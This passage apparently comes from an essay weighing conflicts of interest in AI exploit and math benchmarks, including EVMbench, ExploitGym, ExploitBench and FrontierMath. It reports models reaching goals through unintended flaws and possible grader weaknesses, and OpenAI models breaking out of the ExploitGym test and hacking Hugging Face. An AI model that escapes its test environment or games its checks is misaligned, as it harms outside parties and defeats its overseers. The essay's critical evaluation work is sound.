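| GPT-5.3-Codex, exploit mode | 72.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5, exploit mode | 31.9% | 33.3% |

One score fell and the other rose, which makes sense if OpenAI removed a single vulnerability from exploit mode:

GPT-5.3-Codex: 17.33 ÷ 24 = 72.2%, then 16.33 ÷ 23 = 71.0%

GPT-5: 7.67 ÷ 24 = 31.9%, then 7.67 ÷ 23 = 33.3%

GPT-5.3-Codex would have lost a full point, and GPT-5 would have lost nothing. The change probably came within weeks of the launch. In March, Peng and colleagues quoted exploit scores of 65.2% and 95.7% from a second version of the EVMbench paper, which match 15 and 22 out of 23.

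It is unclear whether OpenAI removed the three vulnerabilities because of OpenZeppelin's audit. The timing fits, but the audit disputed four, and OpenAI gave no reason in the revised announcement. OpenZeppelin's complaint was that the attacks don't work, but if GPT-5.3-Codex earned a full point on the deleted exploit task, it did drain the money in the test environment. The model may have got in by another route or found a weakness in the grader, or that task may have had nothing to do with the audit. OpenAI may have removed the other two because of the audit, or found the errors itself. OpenAI could have settled the matter by stating which tasks it had dropped and why.

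### Paradigm's and OpenAI's ties to Tempo

The Tempo tasks also matter because Paradigm has a stake in Tempo, though the size of that stake is not public. Tempo describes itself as a blockchain for payments, "incubated by Stripe and Paradigm". It is designed for stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that track the value of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Matt Huang, one of Paradigm's two leaders, said in Paradigm's announcement, *Tempo* (2025), that he would run Tempo and keep his job at Paradigm. He also sits on the board of Stripe, a large payments company, according to *Stripe-backed blockchain startup Tempo raises $500 million round* (Schwartz and Weiss, 2025). That round valued Tempo at $5 billion, and Paradigm put no money into it.

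OpenAI's tie to Tempo is weaker. Tempo named it among its initial "design partners", and Paradigm said these companies gave design input. Fortune (2026) still described OpenAI as an early design partner in April 2026. A design partner is more like a prospective customer who gives advice than an owner, and there is no public sign that OpenAI holds shares in Tempo. Anthropic was on the same list, so OpenAI's main competitor had the same connection.

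OpenAI named Tempo as a source of tasks and said it expected stablecoin payments by AI agents to grow. It did not mention that Paradigm, its partner on the benchmark, had helped create Tempo, or that OpenAI had advised on the design. Paradigm's announcement referred to "custom tasks from unreleased contracts" without naming Tempo. Neither tie was secret. Paradigm lists both Tempo and EVMbench on its website, and Help Net Security's article attributes the audit process to Paradigm, but readers had to connect these facts themselves. Even careful readers could miss that Tempo was a source. Peng and colleagues, who had rerun much of the benchmark, wrote that all 120 vulnerabilities came from Code4rena.

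Paradigm also had an older tie to Code4rena. The Block's *Zellic acquires Paradigm-backed smart contract audit platform Code4rena* reported that Paradigm had bought $6 million of the platform's tokens, and Code4rena announced that Paradigm had joined its governing organisation. Zellic, an auditing firm, later bought the platform. It is unclear whether Paradigm kept any interest in it.

It is hard to see how these ties could have improved anybody's score. If OpenZeppelin is right, EVMbench exaggerated the flaws in Tempo's code, which Tempo's backers would not want. The errors look like ordinary mistakes. Still, the two companies should have disclosed the connection, which would have taken one sentence, so that people could check those tasks more carefully.

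For the Tempo tasks, Paradigm could also supply code that was not yet public, so models were unlikely to have seen the flaws in training. But outside auditors had not publicly debated those flaws, as they do in a contest. The tasks best protected against contamination were therefore among the least checked by other people, at least until OpenZeppelin looked at them.

### What OpenAI gains

The most respectable motive for a developer is early warning of dangerous skills. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and decides whether a model has reached the "High" level of risk. In 2025 the group decided that o3 and o4-mini had not, according to OpenAI. By March 2026, OpenAI had shipped its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). A developer making such decisions needs tests that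 its models can't already pass, and it needs them before release.

OpenAI presented EVMbench as a way to track emerging cyber risks. It did not say that any particular score would trigger a safeguard, so the benchmark's role in its release decisions is unclear.

OpenAI also used the EVMbench announcement to promote Aardvark, its security research agent, and to promise $10 million in credits for defenders. It urged developers to make AI-assisted auditing part of their work. This is sensible advice, but OpenAI could also gain from it because it sells models that developers would use for auditing.

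These two motives conflict. A high score helps with marketing but can also lead to delays, extra monitoring and filters that annoy paying customers, so for its risk assessment a developer might prefer a test that understates what the model can do. This conflict gives some protection against a benchmark that is consistently biased in one direction. It gives less protection against selective use, where a developer quotes the high score to customers and stresses the test's limitations to regulators, even though both statements could be true.

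The leading developer has a commercial reason to want harder benchmarks, while a developer that is behind loses nothing when an easy test makes all models look equal. Anthropic wrote that, when it released Claude Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to capture what the model could do. It later reported that Mythos Preview beat every other model tested on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and its own SCONE-bench. Epoch AI independently supports Anthropic's complaint about easy benchmarks. It found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people had used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, which hid a large difference in exploit writing. In this case, the leading developer's interest in a harder test matches the public's.

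Less obviously, a developer that builds a widely used benchmark gains influence over what people count as dangerous. In EVMbench, danger means draining money from a contract on a small, clean, private blockchain. OpenAI acknowledged that this leaves out attacks that depend on precise timing, attacks across several blockchains, and the heavily scrutinised contracts that hold much of the money. These are mostly sensible limits for a first version. But if customers, journalists and governments adopt the benchmark as the standard measure, a model that is unusually good at the excluded attacks will look no more dangerous than one that isn't. This could happen without OpenAI intending it, if it built the test around the attacks that are easiest to grade.

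### What Paradigm gains

Paradigm wrote that it wanted "visibility into and influence over" the risks that AI could create for cryptocurrency. A large theft can ruin a company in its portfolio and frighten customers away from the others. Paradigm therefore has a better reason than OpenAI to want an accurate test, because a test that understated the threat would leave its investments exposed.

Paradigm also builds tools, and it turned the EVMbench harness into an auditing agent that it offers on its website. It predicted that AI agents would do a growing share of audits and hoped the project would be an "accelerant". The agent looks necessary when exploit scores are high and useful when detection scores rise. Alarming scores therefore help Paradigm's tools, but they could hurt its investments if they put people off cryptocurrency. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

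The attention a joint benchmark brings is also valuable to an investor. Investment firms compete for founders, and a joint project with OpenAI shows founders that a firm understands AI and can get access to the people building it. Paradigm says that it supports open-source projects even where there may be no direct commercial incentive, and most of what it lists is free software that anyone can use. An outsider can't really tell how much of this is generosity and how much is a long-term investment in its reputation.

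Companies with no part in the project also used the scores. Cantina repeated the 72.2% figure in a post that ended by inviting worried readers to contact it about its services. The figure was free advertising for Cantina, and the company had no reason to dwell on the contamination problem.

### Can anyone else build these tests?

The best argument for letting companies with a stake in the results sponsor a benchmark is that they employ most of the few people who can write working attacks. Paradigm had the experts and the unreleased code, and OpenAI had the models and the staff to build the harness. Neither had to win a grant. If only parties without a stake could build such benchmarks, there would be fewer of them, and some would be worse.

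That argument is weaker for smart contracts than for most software, because blockchains keep a public record of every attack. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from Ohio State University and the University of Washington, uses that record to build a benchmark from 541 real attacks on nine blockchains, more than four times the number of vulnerabilities in EVMbench. Like EVMbench, it covers detection, exploitation and patching. The grader scores exploits by how much money they would have made on a copy of the historical blockchain. It tests patches by replaying the original attack, which must now fail, and legitimate transactions, which must still work. University researchers can evidently do this kind of work without OpenAI or Paradigm as a partner.

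Competitors also have the skill to check a sponsor's benchmark and a motive to do it properly. OpenZeppelin was able to publish its objections 12 days after the launch because OpenAI and Paradigm had released the tasks. The threat that AI poses to audit firms probably increased its interest. Expertise is a good reason to let interested parties build a test, but it doesn't justify making them its only judges.

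### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have studied industry-funded evidence for much longer than AI researchers have. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the Cochrane network of medical researchers, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion, and their conclusions matched their own results less often.

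Poor methods don't seem to explain this. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received the treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that those checks miss an industry bias. A company could introduce it before a trial starts, by picking a weak competitor to compare its drug with, or afterwards, by choosing which results to publish.

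One limit of the review is that companies may prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results even if nobody distorted the trials. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products worked and low on conclusions. They had only four papers on side effects, and the estimate was too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

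Some of this applies fairly directly to AI benchmarks. A developer chooses the competing models and the harness they run in, much as a drug company chooses the comparison treatment. It also decides which score to announce. The EVMbench results at least resemble this pattern, since OpenAI's model came first at exploitation when OpenAI ran the test and third when someone else did. One benchmark with 24 exploit vulnerabilities can't establish a bias, and the 1.27 is not an estimate of how much any AI score is inflated.

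Unlike a drug company, which always wants its drug to work, a developer measuring dangerous skills may want a high score for the launch and a low one for the risk assessment. A benchmark is also far easier to repeat than a drug trial. Peng and colleagues reran most of EVMbench in nine days, while few people could repeat a drug trial in nine months. But the rerun was possible only because the models were on sale. For an unreleased model, the medical evidence is a better guide to how far to trust the score.

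## When AI companies help academics build a benchmark, who decides how it works?

University researchers seem like a good alternative to companies that test their own models, because they have no model to sell and care more about a reputation for careful work than about which company comes first. But they still need the companies' models, and sometimes the companies' staff. In May 2026, two academic-led teams published tests of exploit writing within days of each other. Both teams said the academics had been in control, but Anthropic's account of one project conflicts with the researchers' own.

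### What the two benchmarks ask of a model

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each based on a real flaw that the software's makers have since fixed. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, such as video and encryption software, 185 involve Chrome's V8, and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to build an attack that runs unauthorized code, and must retrieve a secret flag to prove the attack worked. By default, Wang and colleagues withhold the patch that fixed the flaw and switch off the standard mitigations.

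Old software often has several flaws, so a model may get the flag by a route the researchers didn't intend. Two AI judges, one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6, therefore read the record of each successful attack, and people decide when the judges disagree. Under the researchers' instructions, an attack "must rely on the given vulnerability" for a meaningful step, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a July 2026 post by a contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter who obtained an extract of the instructions.

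ExploitBench is much smaller. Lee and Brumley chose 41 flaws, all in V8, and left the mitigations on. They give the model the patch, so it can find the flaw mostly by reading. They credit the model with up to 16 capabilities in five tiers, rather than a single pass or fail. In the lowest tier, the model only has to reach the flawed code. The higher tiers require it to trigger the flaw, gain some control inside V8's sandbox (a walled-off area of memory that limits the damage from an attack), get out of the sandbox and, at the top, run code of its own choosing.

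Fixed programs grade every tier. For the harder tiers, the program gives the attack a random challenge and repeats it three times with the memory rearranged, so an answer copied from one round fails in the next. This caught 429 submissions that contained a leaked or guessed memory address. The model has 300 turns, thinking and then acting in each, and three attempts at each flaw. It gets credit for any capability it shows in at least one attempt.

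### The same models under different rules

Wang and colleagues published enough detail to show how much their rules matter. The table gives the two strongest models' results on ExploitGym.

| What counts | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any captured flag, mitigations off | 226 of 898 (25.2%) | 210 of 898 (23.4%) |
| Intended flaw only, mitigations off (the official score) | 157 of 898 (17.5%) | 120 of 898 (13.4%) |
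| Intended flaw only, mitigations on | 45 of 898 (5.0%) | 21 of 898 (2.3%) |
| Official rule, kernel tasks only | 12 of 193 (6.2%) | 22 of 193 (11.4%) |

Depending on the row of the table, Mythos Preview scores 8% higher than GPT-5.5, 31% higher, more than twice as high, or far lower. Wang and colleagues regard the kernel tasks as an especially important sign of advanced ability, because the kernel's memory is hard to predict and many of its flaws depend on precise timing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of both benchmarks, describes Mythos Preview as one of only two models able to write kernel exploits frequently. The text doesn't mention that the other model wrote nearly twice as many, though a chart in the post breaks the scores down by type of software.

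The official rule counts some of the most worrying behaviour as failure. Wang and colleagues found that models often came across a nearby, more useful flaw while studying the intended one and switched to it. In a few cases, a model gave up on the intended flaw and searched for an entirely new way in.

The 5.0% in the third row is a minimum. The researchers switched the mitigations back on only for tasks that a model had already solved, so Mythos Preview had a second attempt at 157 tasks and none at the other 741. A model that fails a task without mitigations will usually fail it with them too, but each model made only one attempt without them, and some of those failures must have been bad luck. It is also fair to say, though it sounds much more alarming, that 45 of 157 attacks (29%) survived the mitigations.

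The number of solvable tasks isn't certain either, because some of the flaws can only crash a program. The researchers told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of the tasks were probably solvable with mitigations off. Epoch AI therefore calculated the scores out of about 584 tasks, or 65% of the 898, which raises Mythos Preview to 27% and GPT-5.5 to 21%. The mix of tasks also affects the scores, since more than half come from ordinary programs. Giving each of the three types of software equal weight would put Mythos Preview at 15.8% and GPT-5.5 at 13.2%, cutting the gap from 4.1 percentage points to 2.6.

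Both benchmarks include V8, which allows a rough comparison. With mitigations on, Mythos Preview solved 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 tasks (9%), while on ExploitBench it used 18 of 41 flaws (44%) to run its own code. Lee and Brumley's test was easier because they chose flaws that experts knew or strongly suspected could lead to a full attack, supplied the patch, and allowed three attempts. None of these choices is unreasonable, but neither percentage measures the share of Chrome flaws that AI can exploit.

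Scoring each flaw by the best of three attempts makes a large difference on its own. Mythos Preview escaped the sandbox on 21 of the 41 flaws (51%) by that measure, but in only 41 of its 123 separate attempts (33%).

When the harness coached GPT-5.5, for example by urging it to continue after it stopped early, the number of flaws on which it gained some control inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, coaching lowered the number from 16 to 8. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws with coaching and 18 without, and Cheng and colleagues combined the two conditions to reach 21. Lee and Brumley used the uncoached figure as their main result because coached results partly reflect how well a model follows instructions.

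Their tiers also reveal a gap between models that a simpler test would miss. Without coaching, Mythos Preview triggered 37 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 triggered 27, so a benchmark that stopped there would make the two look fairly similar. At the top tier, Mythos Preview scored 18 and GPT-5.5 scored zero.

### Two hours or 300 turns

Lee and Brumley object to ExploitGym's two-hour limit. They argue that a time limit penalises a model whose developer has slow servers that day, and that a spending limit penalises a model whose developer charges more. They prefer to count turns, which they call the same unit of effort for every model. As evidence against the time limit, they cite a roughly eightfold difference in the number of turns models took under it.

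That evidence is weaker than it looks. The model at the bottom of the range, Claude Opus 4.7, made only 54 calls per task because it usually gave up, after 14 minutes on average. Dividing each model's calls by its working time gives a better comparison:

GPT-5.5: 375.4 calls ÷ 69.8 minutes ≈ 5.4 calls a minute

Claude Mythos Preview: 289.3 calls ÷ 102.1 minutes ≈ 2.8 calls a minute

The slowest model, GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai, made 2.1 calls a minute, so the fastest model was actually about 2.6 times as fast. Speed still affects the results. GPT-5.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Mythos Preview, so a time limit favours GPT-5.5 and a limit on turns favours Mythos Preview.

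Turns aren't equal either. ExploitBench's instructions urge the model to take several actions at once where it can, and Lee and Brumley found that some models wrote about three times as much per turn as others. A model that thinks at length before each step gets more out of 300 turns, but it costs more to run. Mythos Preview cost about four times as much per run as GPT-5.5. Counting turns suits Anthropic, but OpenAI benefits about as much from counting tokens. When OpenAI presented its later model GPT-5.6 Sol, it said the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens.

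The right limit depends on the purpose. A defender who wants to know how soon an attack might follow a patch cares about hours, and attackers care about hours and money. A researcher comparing how well models reason has a better case for counting turns. Lee and Brumley's results suggest that the turn limit didn't hold the weaker models back, because failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. Mythos Preview also came first under both systems.

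There is no sign that Anthropic had any say in the choice of 300 turns. A time limit would have created a different problem, because a developer that runs its own model also decides how fast its servers are. In ExploitGym, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview under a time limit.

### Programs or AI judges

Lee and Brumley also criticise the use of AI models as graders. A judge made by one of the companies under test might favour that company, and any AI judge might grade the same attack differently on another day. Their own grading programs always give the same result for the same submission. They say this consistency also makes the benchmark useful for training models, which is a different use from measuring danger.

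The criticism applies to only part of ExploitGym's grading. A program checks the flag first, and the judges see only the attacks that pass, so a judge can take points away from a model but can't give it points for an attack that failed. The most a judge biased toward Mythos Preview could do is raise its score from 157 to 226.

To test the judges, Wang and colleagues had two of their researchers independently label 59 successful attacks, dropping one that neither could decide. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them on all 58 others, and the Claude judge agreed on 56. In both of its mistakes, the Claude judge accepted an attack that had used an unrelated flaw. These mistakes matter more because only the Claude judge graded the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, so there were no disagreements between judges for people to review.

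That could have added roughly 5 flag captures to Mythos Preview's score of 157. The researchers had rejected 28 of the 58 attacks, and Claude wrongly accepted 2 of those 28, or about 7%. Claude rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 flag captures. If it missed 7% of those it should have rejected, it should have rejected about 74, and the correct score would be about 152. Two errors are too few to give a reliable rate, but even if Claude missed a quarter of them, the correct score would be 134, still more than GPT-5.5's 120.

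Fixed programs also have weaknesses. Lee and Brumley had to add about 1,000 lines of code to V8 to check the upper tiers, and the final check works only because of a particular feature of V8. Another browser would need its own version, and a benchmark as varied as ExploitGym would need many. Lee and Brumley accept that ExploitGym's simpler flag is better for measuring how many flaws lead to any successful attack.

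The final check also shows that the model's code ran, but apparently not which flaw let it run. Lee and Brumley consider their grading aligned with the intended task by design, but stronger models may weaken that claim. When OpenAI tested its Astra model on its own version of ExploitBench, the model found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. A person or a model has to read the transcript to decide whether an attack like that counts.

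### Where the companies touched the measurements

Nine of ExploitGym's 16 authors work at UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, UC Santa Barbara or Arizona State University. The other seven work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, all of which had models in the test. According to a note on the paper's first page, the academics developed the design and methods. Wang and colleagues don't say what feedback the companies gave on the design or whether it led to any changes.

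Anthropic's help went further, since it ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Those runs differed from the others in more than who ran them:

- Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions, and no other model did.
- Only one judge graded the two models' attacks.
- Only these two models had a second test with a six-hour limit.
- Wang and colleagues name the version of every other model but give none for Mythos Preview, and they don't give its cost.

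The extra file is the hardest to assess, because Wang and colleagues don't reproduce it. They acknowledge that tailored instructions could improve a model's score, and they found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often quit early after deciding that a flaw was impossible to exploit. If the file told Mythos Preview to keep trying, it gave the model the help that those two needed. If it only described the test machine's layout, it probably made little difference. Cheng and colleagues, two of whom are also ExploitGym authors, wrote that all models ran with identical prompts. They may have meant the main prompt, which was the same for every model, but the statement doesn't match the paper.

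The missing version matters because Epoch AI distinguishes two versions of Mythos Preview, an early one close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and a much stronger one from April. Whoever runs an unreleased model chooses the version, and outsiders can't check which one was used.

These differences are disclosed, apart from the contents of the file, and they seem too small to explain a lead of 37 tasks. There is also decent evidence that the companies didn't control what the paper reported. Three of its authors work at Google, and it reports that Google's Gemini solved 12 tasks. It also reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. The Google employees don't seem to have supplied private data either. Google keeps the inputs that its automated bug-finding system generates for V8 secret, so the researchers recovered similar ones from tests that came with the public patches.

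Having three rival companies on one paper probably helped, because an OpenAI researcher has every reason to object to a rule that favours Claude, and an Anthropic researcher can object to one that favours GPT. This check works for the design, which all of them could see, but it can't work for runs of a model that only Anthropic can operate.

ExploitBench involved no such rivals. Lee and Brumley say that Anthropic had no part in the measurements and that they alone ran all the experiments. A week after the date on Lee and Brumley's paper, Cheng and colleagues gave a different account, saying that Anthropic had run all the Claude models and then given the results and transcripts to the researchers, who verified them.

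The two accounts can't both be literally true of the same runs. Perhaps Lee and Brumley count only the grading as measurement, in which case their programs did measure everything. Or they may have run the models for the paper, and Anthropic may have rerun them for the benchmark's website, whose figures already differed from the paper's when Anthropic published its post. The Claude models made five attempts at each flaw and all the others made three, which fits Anthropic's account, since one would expect such a difference if different people had run them. If Anthropic did run the models, the $137,000 estimated earlier is the value of work Anthropic did for the researchers, and the credits must have paid for something else.

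Fixed grading makes this less serious than it sounds. Lee and Brumley could rerun any saved exploit through their programs for almost nothing and check whether it worked. That would expose an invented success, but not whether somebody had discarded bad runs or given the model extra help. They guarded against discarded runs by using the three lowest-numbered of the five attempts, which stopped anyone from picking the best three, provided that nobody chose the numbers afterwards.

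Lee and Brumley's check of the transcripts for cheating is less reassuring. They report results for 615 runs, but nine models making three attempts at each of 41 flaws comes to 1,107 runs in the main condition, and they don't explain the difference. The five models from companies other than Anthropic account for exactly 615 runs, although other combinations would fit too. If the reported results cover only those five models, they leave out the runs that Anthropic says it carried out. Outsiders can't check Mythos Preview's runs themselves because its transcripts aren't public.

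### What the academics gain and risk

The obvious gain for academics is access to better models, which also lets them work faster. ExploitGym tested a version of GPT-5.5 dated 23 April 2026, and the paper is dated 11 May, so the team ran 898 tasks, graded the results and wrote them up in 18 days or less. A group that had to get past a safety filter for each task would still have been testing when the next model came out.

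Academics also gain users for their benchmarks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Z.ai all use ExploitGym, according to The Star's *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm*, a Bloomberg interview with Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley researchers. Benchmark builders measure success mainly by adoption, and a test is more likely to be adopted if the leading companies helped to shape it. This gives academics a reason to keep the companies happy even when the companies don't pay them.

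Curiosity matters too. Brumley was already publishing research on programs that write exploits automatically in 2011. He explained on Bugcrowd's website that he decided to collect data because people kept asking him whether Mythos had ended human security work or was over-hyped. Lee was personally surprised when Mythos Preview carried out a plan for exploiting a V8 flaw that he and another expert had once discussed and dismissed as too complicated. That is a very good result for a researcher to have in a paper and very good publicity for Anthropic, and Cheng and colleagues quoted Lee on it at length.

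Brumley is an academic and also the chief AI and science officer of Bugcrowd. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) reported that Bugcrowd launched ExploitBench in collaboration with Carnegie Mellon experts. Brumley called it the first independent benchmark of its kind. Bugcrowd doesn't make AI models that compete with Claude or GPT, so he has a fair claim to independence from the developers. But it sells security services, and its business depends on how AI affects demand for human hackers. It is hard to say which result would suit Bugcrowd best, because high scores frighten customers into buying more testing, while low scores suggest that they still need people. The paper lists Brumley's affiliation but doesn't describe what Bugcrowd contributed.

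The main risk for academics is that they depend on developers for access to unreleased models. A developer embarrassed by a team's results may give its next model to somebody else. Nothing suggests that either team softened its results for this reason, and a developer that punished critics would lose the credibility that academic testers bring.

Academics also lose control of a benchmark once other people run it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the ExploitGym test and hacked Hugging Face. Jingxuan He told Bloomberg that his team had expected models to cheat and had built in a way to detect it, but that earlier models had stayed inside the test. *Brief notes* points out that the researchers' instructions told the model to attack one particular flaw, so hacking another company went far beyond the task. It isn't public whether OpenAI had kept those instructions, or whether it had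 turned on the mitigations, which would have made more of the tasks impossible and cheating more tempting. The headlines were about the Berkeley team's test, although OpenAI made those choices.

The same investigation found a copy of CyberGym, an older benchmark from the Berkeley group, on the cloud service Modal, where anyone on the internet could reach it. He said he didn't know who had put it there. Anyone who publishes a benchmark has to accept that strangers will run it badly, and with this kind of benchmark, their mistakes can affect people who have nothing to do with it.

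### What a promise of academic control covers

In a note in the ExploitGym paper, the academics say that they set the design and methods and that companies helped with some runs. This is a fairly modest claim, and it holds up well. They mark the two rows of results that came from Anthropic, so a reader who distrusts those rows can ignore them and still compare five models, with GPT-5.5 in first place.

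Lee and Brumley made a stronger claim, and readers who compare their paper with Anthropic's post have more reason to doubt it. A list of who ran each model, and with which version and instructions, would have been more useful than a general denial that anyone else was involved. It would also have been more convincing, because help from developers is normal in this field and the fixed grading made it fairly harmless.

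Neither team says whether a company could read the paper before publication, ask for changes or delay it. Lee and Brumley had access to Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement whose terms aren't public. Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym paper had seven company employees as authors. Authors normally approve a paper before it appears, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google may each have had some influence over this one that a company supplying only credits would not have had. Even so, the paper reported that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on the kernel and that Gemini solved only 12 tasks.

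Even complete academic control wouldn't make the rules neutral. Wang and colleagues had good reasons for requiring models to use the intended flaw, and the requirement removed 90 successes from GPT-5.5's total and 69 from Mythos Preview's. Someone has to make such choices, and it is better if that person has no model being tested. But readers can see the effect of this choice only because the researchers published the counts with and without the requirement.

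The promise also applies only to the runs in the paper. OpenAI has described ExploitGym as the work of Berkeley researchers "in collaboration with OpenAI and other frontier labs", which lends the academics' authority to scores that OpenAI later produced itself. ExploitBench's researchers lost their influence even faster, since OpenAI had replaced the software flaws in the benchmark with its own selection about four months after they published it.

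## What happens when one developer owns the questions?

FrontierMath, the mathematics test that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI, is an unusually well-documented case of a developer owning a test used on its own models, though it is not a dual-use benchmark. After a public dispute in January 2025, Epoch published the main terms of its agreement with OpenAI. The teams behind EVMbench, ExploitGym and ExploitBench have published nothing as specific.

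For the test, mathematicians write new problems that would take a specialist hours or days. Each has an answer that a computer can check, often a whole number. The model can reason and run code before it submits an answer, which scores one point or nothing.

### The contract

The terms, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, were these:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
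- OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems, which Epoch was still finishing.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch may not share the problems or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement.

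The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. The amount OpenAI paid is not public. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the size of nearly every large donation but no sums for client work, which includes FrontierMath.

Epoch pointed out that a client usually owns what it commissions. Oddly, though, Epoch also offered the test to the whole industry as a neutral benchmark. Google's and Anthropic's models were tested on questions that only OpenAI could practise on. The sharing ban also meant that no other research group could run the full test or check it for mistakes without OpenAI's agreement.

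The right to test any model and publish the results was important, though, because without it OpenAI could have blocked a result that put a competitor first.

### Six weeks without a sponsor's name

When Epoch launched FrontierMath on 7 November 2024, it had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose their partnership but had not yet received it, so the first four versions of the paper did not mention OpenAI. Epoch presented the problems as new and unpublished, which was supposed to rule out contamination. The best models solved under 2% of them.

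On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 25.2%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The acknowledgement did not mention ownership or access to the solutions. Readers learned about both in January, after an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, an online forum, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about OpenAI's role. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised (Fortune, 2025), and Epoch published the terms.

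More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or use online editing tools. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the LessWrong post. Meanwhile, OpenAI had a copy of the answers. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported that, according to the mathematician Carina Hong, six contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's exclusive access.

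Besiroglu first said that the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing who funded the work and who could see the data. Epoch later said the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if Epoch was free to say "an AI company" but not "OpenAI". Epoch told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, without naming it, but did not do so systematically. So OpenAI and Epoch were both responsible for the secrecy.

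Critics objected that some contributors would have refused the work if they had known who was paying. Epoch had no real defence, and Besiroglu admitted that it should have pushed harder for openness in the negotiations. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started, and began contacting the existing ones individually.

Others worried that OpenAI could train its models on the problems. Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. Several people told him to get the promise in writing, but one contributor said that wouldn't be very reassuring either, because it was unclear how anyone could check whether OpenAI kept it. That seems right, though breaking a written promise would have done OpenAI more harm if an employee ever revealed it. Epoch did not list a ban on training among the contract terms it published.

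A subtler objection was that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them. Three hundred problems are very little training data, but they work very well as a test. A developer that holds them can test dozens of experimental models a week and keep whichever changes raise the score, while a competitor has to wait for Epoch to test its finished model. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This is believable, since OpenAI had little time with the problems before it announced o3, but his statement doesn't cover later models.

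### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without running its own test. OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10% on 18 April (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

There are good innocent explanations for this, though it looks damning. The main one is that Epoch tested a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the public o3 was not the model it had shown in December. OpenAI had tuned the public version for chat and products, and gave it less computing power for each answer. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said in December that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI had also published a lower score at the time that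 matched Epoch's later figure, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

The test had changed too. OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests this as a possible cause, along with a more powerful harness at OpenAI. But the new problems can't account for the whole gap. Suppose the December model solved 45 of the 180 problems, which is 25%, and would have failed all of the roughly 110 that Epoch added:

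45 ÷ 290 ≈ 16%

That is still well above 10%, so the model, its computing budget or the harness must explain the remainder.

Results from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that OpenAI doesn't own, also support the innocent explanation. Scores fell sharply there too between December and April. On the first version, ARC-AGI-1, the December model scored 76% with a low computing budget and 88% with a high one, while the public o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on its medium one. The comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI had trained the December model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and did not train the public one on it directly.

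None of this proves that the 25.2% was free of contamination. The holdout set did not exist in December, so there was no set of unseen answers to compare it with. The journalist Montti reported that Glazer had promised an "airtight" test of o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen. But once OpenAI had replaced the December model, testing the public model could no longer show whether the December score was contaminated.

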